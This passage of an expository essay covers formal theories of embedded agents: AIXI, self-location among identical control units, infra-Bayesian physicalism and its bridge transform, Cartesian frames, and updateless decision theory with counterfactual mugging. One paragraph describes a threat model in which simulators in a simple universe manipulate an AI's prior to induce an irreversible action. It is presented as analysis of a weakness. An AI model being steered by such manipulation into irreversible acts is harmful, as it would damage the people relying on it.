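The specialist's argument also treats AIXI as a policy fixed at the start, so damage can change only what reaches the policy or what happens to its commands. If heat reverses the unit's commands on their way to the switch, a unit that foresees this can plan to send the opposite commands. Such a plan doesn't help if the heat damages the unit itself, as the heater's high setting could. The specialist is right that AIXI needs no upgrades, because its imaginary chip already computes functions that no real chip can. But a physical unit could benefit from a faster chip, and it can work this out only if it knows that its reasoning runs on the chip.

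### Which of several identical units?

So far, the bridge has had one correct place to lead. Now suppose a building has five control units that have all received the same readings. Their next readings may differ, but a unit can't work out which of the five it is, even from a complete physical description of the building. It therefore has to divide its credence among the five places, a problem philosophers call self-location.

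Solomonoff's prior divides the unit's credence among the five places according to how easy they are to describe. Suppose the routine for the unit in the lobby takes 200 bits, and the routine for each of the other four takes 202. The two extra bits give each of the four a quarter of the lobby's weight, so the unit's credence that it is in the lobby is 0.5, and its credence for each of the other places is 0.125. If only the lobby is about to turn cold and the sensor is perfect, the unit's credence that its next reading will be "cold" is also 0.5. If the unit treated the five places equally, that credence would be 0.2.

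It is hard to see why a place should be more likely to be the unit's own because it is easy to describe. If the universe contains infinitely many candidate places, any prior has to favour some of them, since equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. But this doesn't show that description length is the right basis for favouring them, and that length varies with the choice of universal machine.

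The same problem affects comparisons between universes. Filan mentions in the interview that some people consider a universe with ten copies of them ten times as likely as one with a single copy, while others consider the two equally likely. Solomonoff's prior can give either answer. Suppose one universe contains one unit and another contains eight, with equally simple laws. If picking out one of the eight takes three extra bits, each of the eight programs has an eighth of the weight of the single program, so the two universes have equal total weight. If it takes no extra bits, the universe with eight units has eight times the total weight of the other.

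Kosoy thinks that needing extra bits to locate the agent in a universe also leaves agents open to manipulation, an argument she attributes to Paul Christiano. Suppose that intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws want to influence ours. They simulate what a powerful AI system here would observe, and write the results somewhere that is easy to specify in terms of their own physics. If this makes the bridge 100 bits shorter, the AI will consider it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely that it is in the simulation. The simulators can then choose when to make their predictions diverge from our reality, and so induce the AI to do something irreversible before it discovers the error.

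The beings don't have to exist for this to work, because Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every computable universe. But the 100 bits are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that a universe with simple enough laws would produce such beings, or that they could predict the AI's situation well enough. The argument identifies a weakness in a prior that favors short bridges, but doesn't establish how serious it is.

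### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy and Appel try to remove the extraction routine from the hypothesis. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, represents an agent's beliefs by sets of probability distributions. A single distribution gives one probability that the room is cold, but a set might contain every distribution in which that probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. The agent doesn't consider any distribution in the set more likely than another, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected utility.

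For example, suppose that the correct heater setting earns 10, the wrong one earns 0, and a low setting earns 4 whatever the temperature. If the probability of cold is between 0.3 and 0.8, turning the heater on has an expected value of at least 3, leaving it off at least 2, and the low setting exactly 4. The unit chooses the low setting. If it had averaged the two ends of the range to a single credence of 0.55, it would have turned the heater on, with an expected value of 5.5.

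A set of probability distributions can help when the world is too large for the agent to describe. Kosoy's example in the interview with Filan is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered ones don't match anything in the agent's prior. An agent with a single distribution has to guess how the odd bits behave, perhaps that each is 1 with probability one half. If the guess is wrong, the errors can stop it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An agent with a set can avoid making any assumption about the odd bits. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value it calculated.

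### Which programs does the universe run?

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is about both the state of the physical universe and a table that lists the result of every program the agent might care about. Different hypotheses can describe the universe in different terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. Mathematics determines the correct table, but an agent with limited computing power may not know it, just as most people don't know the hundredth digit of pi.

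The hypothesis connects the physical world to the results of programs. If a pocket calculator is about to multiply 7 by 9, for example, the number on its display depends on the result of a multiplication program. Kosoy and Appel use such connections to define when the universe runs a program. Roughly, it does so if the physical world would look different had the program's result been different. The bridge transform is the procedure that works out from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs.

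For each possible physical history, the transform gives the set of tables that the history leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later account of the theory, describes the transform as a formal version of the view that something exists if the universe carries out a certain computation. In its example, if every remaining table gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe has run that multiplication. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer. In such a universe, nobody has worked out the answer in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

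When there is only one program, with two possible results, the transform reduces to a simple formula. Suppose the program is the control unit's own, run on a history that ends in "cold", and its result is "on" or "off". The unit's hypothesis gives the following probabilities for the room an hour later:

| Result of the program | Room warm | Room cold |
|---|---|---|
| "On" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Off" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

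The difference between the two rows is their total variation distance:

d = ½ × (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6

Kosoy and Appel prove that the universe then runs the program with probability at least d. Under this hypothesis, the universe therefore runs the unit's program on a history ending in "cold" with probability at least 0.6. If the rows were identical, d would be 0, and the hypothesis wouldn't imply that the unit ever receives that reading. If the hypothesis also covered the position of the switch, and the switch always followed the program's result, the two rows would have no outcome in common, so d would be 1 and the universe would certainly run the program.

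This replaces the extraction routine. The unit's program takes a history as input, so if the universe runs it on a history ending in "cold", a unit in that universe receives the reading "cold". The hypothesis doesn't have to give the unit's address, because the unit knows its own program and can look for anything in the universe that depends on the program's result. The towel also loses its special status, because a law that changes when one camera goes dark now has to include a full description of that camera. A universe that never runs the program can't account for the unit's percepts, so theories of how such units came to exist can be relevant evidence. Kosoy's example is evolution, which she thinks a dualistic agent can't use to explain its own existence.

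A universe might also run the program on a history that never happened, for example if someone starts a copy of the unit with invented memories. If the unit had to plan for such copies, it could never rely on its memory, so it couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the unit responsible for its choice after a given history only if the universe has also run its program at every earlier stage of that history.

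### Why a single distribution isn't enough

Kosoy says the bridge transform needs sets of distributions, and that with a single distribution it implies, more or less, that the universe is always running every program. This is because of how the transform tests whether a program is running. It replaces one result of the program with another, leaves the physical state unchanged, and checks whether the hypothesis still allows the resulting belief. If the hypothesis allows it, the physical world may not depend on the result.

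Suppose the unit gives each of a program's two possible results, 0 and 1, a probability of one half, and nothing in the room depends on the result. Replacing 0 with 1 gives a distribution in which the result is certainly 1. This differs from the unit's original distribution, so the transform wrongly implies that the universe is running the program. If the unit's belief is instead the set of all distributions over the two results, the new distribution is also in the set, so the transform allows for the possibility that the program isn't running. The unit must also be uncertain in this stronger sense about its own program, or it can't compare what would happen under different choices.

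### Copies that don't count

For an agent of this kind, the number of copies of it in the universe doesn't matter, because the universe either runs its program on a given history or doesn't. Kosoy defends this by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms might seem to count as two copies, but it's less clear whether two servers side by side do, or a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. A computer with thick wires doesn't seem to run the program more times than one with thin wires.

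This removes the need to divide credence among the five units, but only while their readings are identical. When the lobby turns cold, the universe runs the program on one history ending in "cold" and on another ending in "warm". The hypothesis includes both histories, and the theory gives no probability for which one the unit should expect to see. Kosoy and Appel make a similar point, suggesting that agents like us may need an additional theory to predict which copy's experiences will be ours. A critic could say that this brings back the question of self-location that the bridge transform seemed to remove. A defender can answer that the agent only needs to choose well, which it can do by considering both histories and deciding how much each matters.

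### Nothing can be worse than nothing

The original theory restricts what an agent can want. In the heater example, adding the switch to the description raised the minimum probability that the program was running from 0.6 to 1. A more detailed description can always reveal more running programs, so the agent can never be certain that the universe isn't running a given program. The agent judges its choices by the worst case, and if it wants a program not to run, the worst case is that the program runs whatever the agent does. So only preferences that favour more running programs can affect its decisions. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

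Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The agent must rank a universe where it has neither experience as the worst and one where it has both as the best. More generally, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent of this kind, and another copy of it can never make things worse, even if the copy is miserable. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so they don't seem to be such agents.

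Kosoy and Appel find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also suggest that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death to suffering may give some credence to an afterlife. The last possibility they offer is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. In a later review, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

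*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform to start from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. An agent can then believe that some program isn't running and can prefer that it doesn't run. A selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to judge a universe by how well its best-off copy does.

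The drawback of this change is that making a hypothesis more precise can add possibilities, whereas with the original transform it could only rule them out. If an agent knows nothing about how a program's result relates to the physical world, the new transform treats the two as completely unrelated. If the agent then rules out one of the results, the transform can allow a connection that it had excluded before. For total ignorance, the new behaviour seems worse than the original, which left every connection open.

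Both versions also allow an agent to care only about computations. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy accepts that such an agent can't prefer a real object to a simulation of it. If the control unit's goal is to keep the pipes from freezing, it has to care about a program that simulates the pipes, and a computer running that program elsewhere would satisfy it equally well. Kosoy says one can find this either objectionable or liberating, but it is a problem for anyone who owns the real pipes.

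### Has the cost of the bridge gone?

The unit no longer needs an extraction routine, but its hypothesis must still connect the results of its program to the physical world. The table above relies on the assumption that the room's temperature depends on whether the program returns "on" or "off". Kosoy proposes that the agent start with a simplicity prior over every possible connection, including none, and let the evidence narrow them down. But she says that she and Appel haven't explicitly defined this prior, and they haven't proved that an agent using it would learn faster than one whose hypotheses must include extraction routines. Specifying these connections may therefore take as many bits as specifying a bridge.

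Kosoy also allows that some dualistic agents might discover physicalism. AIXI can't, because it would need a hypothesis that contains its own program, and that program would be infinitely long. But an agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its program might. In that case the theory would describe what such agents end up believing, and designers wouldn't have to build it in.

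The approach also requires agents to know their own programs. A computer program can obtain its own code by a standard technique, but a person can't, so the theory doesn't directly explain how people locate themselves in the world that physics describes. Even if an agent can read its own code, someone has to choose its possible observations in advance, because its program still takes sequences of actions and observations as input.

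## Can observation be defined without assuming an input channel?

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts from the agent's options instead of a list of possible observations. It defines what an agent can observe by what the agent can make its choices depend on.

A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. In Garrabrant's example, an agent that sees the weather before going out decides whether to carry an umbrella:

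| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. The agent can observe an event S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and to the same world as a₁ otherwise.

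Rain passes this test. If a₀ is "always carry" and a₁ is "never carry", then "carry only in rain" matches a₀ in rain and a₁ in sun. Every other pair has such a row too, because the four rows cover every combination of carrying and not carrying in the two kinds of weather. If we delete the two conditional rows, the agent can still carry an umbrella or leave it at home, but its choice can't depend on the weather, so it no longer observes rain.

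The test is strict enough that deleting only the option "carry only in sun" makes rain unobservable, even though the agent can still respond to the weather by carrying an umbrella only in rain. If we instead delete every option except one, the agent can observe every event, because it has no two different options to combine. Adding options can therefore remove an agent's ability to observe an event.

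### Control

An agent can control an event if one of its rows lies entirely inside the event and another entirely outside it. The umbrella agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, since it can always carry one or never carry one. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, since "carry only in rain" guarantees a match and "carry only in sun" guarantees a mismatch. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats neither kind of control as more basic. This approach also avoids having to decide whether a speaker's output is mouth movements or words, a question like Sutton and Barto's about the driver.

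If the table has at least one column, the agent can't both observe and control the same event. Suppose the agent can observe S, and some column contains a world in S (from row a₀) and a world outside S (from row a₁). By the definition, the agent must have an option that matches a₁ if the result is in S and a₀ if it isn't. In this column, that option can't lead to a world in S, because it would have to match a₁, whose result is outside S. It can't lead to a world outside S either, because it would have to match a₀, whose result is in S. So if the agent can observe S, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But if the agent can control S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains worlds both in S and outside it.

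In the umbrella example, an agent that could observe whether it carries an umbrella would have to be able to follow the impossible rule "carry one if and only if you aren't carrying one". Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent observes must in some sense come before those it controls.

In another version of the example, a meteor strikes before the agent is born. This adds a third column, in which every row leads to the same world. The agent now controls nothing, because none of its options rules out the meteor. If we assume there is no meteor and delete its column, the agent regains control over the umbrella. With the column included, the agent counts as observing the meteor, because its options don't differ there and any conditional rule is satisfied trivially. The frame can represent the agent's absence, which AIXI's hypotheses about the anvil could not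 do properly. But it does so only by using "observe" in a sense that doesn't require an observer to exist.

### Several frames for one world

The four umbrella worlds don't determine who the agent is. We can divide them in several ways:

| Agent | Rows and columns | Can observe | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the weather | 4 rows, 2 columns | Rain | Carrying, matching the weather |
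| Person who doesn't | 2 rows, 2 columns | Nothing | Carrying |
| The weather | 2 rows, 2 columns | Nothing | Rain |
| Powerless bystander | 1 row, 4 columns | Everything | Nothing |
| Person and weather together | 4 rows, 1 column | Nothing | Everything |

(The table leaves out events that are certain or impossible. The weather's frame comes from swapping the rows and columns of the frame for a person who doesn't see the weather.)

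Frames can also overlap. Suppose two people share the umbrella decision, and one decides what to do in rain while the other decides what to do in sun. For the first person, the environment includes both the weather and the second person's decision, so this frame has two rows and four columns. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls moving the second person's decision into the environment "externalizing" and treats the first person as a subagent of the pair, as a sales department is of a corporation. Overlapping agents cause no difficulty here, though Hohwy found them unattractive in a theory of the mind.

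The level of description matters too. If the worlds record only whether the person gets wet, "always carry" and "carry only in rain" have identical rows, since both keep the person dry in any weather. So do "never carry" and "carry only in sun". Garrabrant and colleagues merge duplicate rows because they give the agent no additional choice. After merging, the person who sees the weather and the person who doesn't have the same frame. Seeing the weather changes the frame only if the worlds also record something else, such as the nuisance of carrying an umbrella in the sun.

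### What the table leaves out

A frame has no probabilities, so it can't represent partial information. The control unit with its noisy sensor is an example. Its frame has four columns, one for each combination of a cold or warm room with a right or wrong sensor, and four rows, one for each way to respond to a reading. If the worlds record the temperature, the reading and the heater setting, the unit can observe the reading but not the temperature, because no row turns the heater on in both cold columns and off in both warm ones. The same would be true if the sensor were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work.

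The framework describes what an agent could do, not what it believes or will do. Suppose one person sees the rain and another doesn't, but both are committed to carrying an umbrella whatever happens. Each has only one row, so the framework counts both as observing everything, but a theory of belief needs to distinguish between them.

The definition also doesn't determine which table describes a given physical system, so someone has to supply the table before we can recognise observation in it. The umbrella table has conditional rows because the modeller assumed that the agent sees the weather before it chooses. To write a table for the control unit, we would have to know what the unit could have done, even though its program does only one thing in each situation. The framework assumes that the agent is free to choose among its options. Garrabrant's later theory, the subject of AXRP's *Finite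 Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), is meant to model how decisions and predictions depend on each other without taking belief or agency as basic.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Updateless decision theory keeps the inputs but removes the belief update that normally follows them. The agent chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs, as Savage's decision maker does when choosing a derived act. In Savage's examples, the best plan agrees with what the agent would choose after updating on the input. An updateless agent follows its plan even when updating would lead it to choose differently.

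The theory began with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009). Dai treats the world as a program that may run the agent's decision algorithm in one or more places. When the algorithm receives an input, it predicts how the world program would run if it returned each possible output. The supposed output applies wherever the program runs the algorithm on that input, and wherever it runs a different algorithm that always gives the same answers.

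*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes this version and a revision in which Dai's agent compares entire maps. To see why the revision might help, suppose one copy of an agent receives input 1 and another receives input 2, and each earns a reward only if they press different buttons. An agent that considers only the best response to input 1 has to guess what its copy will do with input 2. An agent that compares maps can choose "A for 1 and B for 2". If both copies break ties in the same way, they choose the same map and press different buttons.

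The expected utility of a map f is:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible way for the world programs to run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best map without using its input, then gives the output that the map assigns to that input. What a program does with a given map is a mathematical fact, so M must represent uncertainty about mathematics. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves how to handle this uncertainty as an open problem. The definition also includes the set of possible inputs, so the theory still assumes a list of percepts.

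The formula contains no conditioning, but it can give the same results as Bayes' rule. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. If the first ball is red, a Bayesian agent assigns a probability of 4/9 to the second being red, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. The updateless agent also answers 4/9, because its response to the history "red" affects its score only when the first ball is red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those cases.

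This agreement depends on the response to an input mattering only in worlds where that input arrives.

### Counterfactual mugging

A response can matter in other worlds if someone predicts it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a perfectly reliable and honest predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this before asking for the money.

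| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. An agent that conditionalizes on tails therefore refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

Omega doesn't need to predict perfectly for paying to be worthwhile. If its predictions are right with probability r, paying raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on heads from 1 − r to r. With a fair coin, this increase is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × (2r − 1), which exceeds the expected cost of $50 if r is above 0.505.

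The updating agent would have done better if it had never learned how the coin fell and had kept to the best plan. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that learning affects the payoffs only through the agent's own choice. Here, the prospect that the agent will update and refuse also affects what Omega pays on heads.

The table is also a Cartesian frame in which the agent can't observe tails, even though Omega has told it the result. To observe tails, it would need a row that matches "pay" on tails and "refuse" on heads, losing $100 on tails and receiving nothing on heads. Neither row does this, because an agent that would pay on tails receives $10,000 on heads, so it can't confine its response to the tails world.

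### One policy in several places

Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. The agent's program receives the same message in two places: in the real world if the coin lands tails, and in a simulation if it lands heads. The message is false in the simulation, so the agent can't tell from it how the real coin landed or whether it is being simulated. The same map produces the response in both places. *Another attempt to explain UDT* advises an agent in this kind of position to reason as if "You're all your copies at once."

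An updating agent that knew about the simulation might also pay, because it might be the simulation. But it would have to count the copies carefully. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, and on heads gives $100 and runs two simulations. An agent that assigns a credence of 1/3 to being in each of the three situations, and counts each simulation as earning the full $100, values paying at (2 × $100 − $101) / 3 = $33. But the policy of paying loses 50 cents per game on average, because the two simulations earn only one prize between them. An updateless agent avoids this mistake by comparing the policies' results directly.

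Omega could also make its prediction without a simulation, for example by proving what the agent's program would do. The agent then cannot be a simulated copy, so an agent that updates on the message refuses to pay. Dai's agent still pays, as long as it understands that the proof depends on what its program returns.

The five control units that have received the same readings could use this approach. Each unit can work out what would happen in the building if all five gave the same output, without needing a credence about which of the five it is, but it still has to decide how much each room matters. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which applies updateless reasoning to puzzles about self-location, describes its proposal as a special case of the more general theory. The same approach recommends cooperating with an exact copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

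### Is it irrational to ignore what one has learned?

Critics object that an agent should act on what it knows now. One commenter on Nesov's post asks why anyone would use an old prior instead of the current posterior. Nesov strengthens the objection by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and doesn't land heads in some other branch of reality where the agent could collect the money.

The updateless agent still uses the input. Under its map, it pays when Omega asks, and when it makes predictions it can be certain that the coin landed tails. But it doesn't set the weight of the heads world to zero when it evaluates its policy. The objection is therefore mainly about why an agent's choices should still give weight to a world that it knows isn't actual.

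Defenders reply that updating makes an agent inconsistent over time. According to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that value an act by its effects (causal decision theory) or as Jeffrey does (evidential decision theory) refuse to pay when Omega asks. But if asked before the toss, they would have seen the value of agreeing, so they would have a reason to turn themselves into agents that pay.

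A defender of updating can accept this and still refuse. If the agent hears about the game before the toss, it should sign a contract that penalises refusal. If it hears only afterwards, it has missed the chance to sign, but that doesn't make its later choice irrational. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) similarly defended standard decision theory by arguing that it doesn't count against a decision rule if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

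*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) criticises a closely related theory for judging choices by how well the people who make them fare. Suppose you face two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Whatever you see in the second box, taking both gives you $1,000 more than taking only that one. People who take only the second box nearly always end up richer, but the post argues that taking both is rational. The same argument supports refusing to pay Omega, because nobody who has already seen tails gains by paying, even though people who would pay do better on average.

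*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but presents them as cooperation with one's past self. This makes paying seem less strange, since people often keep promises after the benefit has gone. However, Nesov's agent never made a promise, so it would have to honour a promise it only would have made.

It is also unclear which prior the agent should use. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that before meeting either, the agent assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. If p is 0.5, an agent that never updates should refuse Omega even after meeting it and becoming certain that No-mega won't appear. One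 participant replied that No-mega becomes very unlikely once Omega has appeared, but another pointed out that this is updating. If the agent may update on having met Omega but not on the coin, the theory has to explain why.

In his original account, Dai describes the agent as having preferences about how a set of programs should run, and uses a probability distribution over the programs to help represent those preferences. This suggests a different reading of the prior, in which the weights measure how much the agent cares about each program. On that reading, an agent that keeps some weight on heads after seeing tails isn't making a mistake about the evidence. But an agent that cares only about what actually happens can then refuse to pay without making a mistake either.
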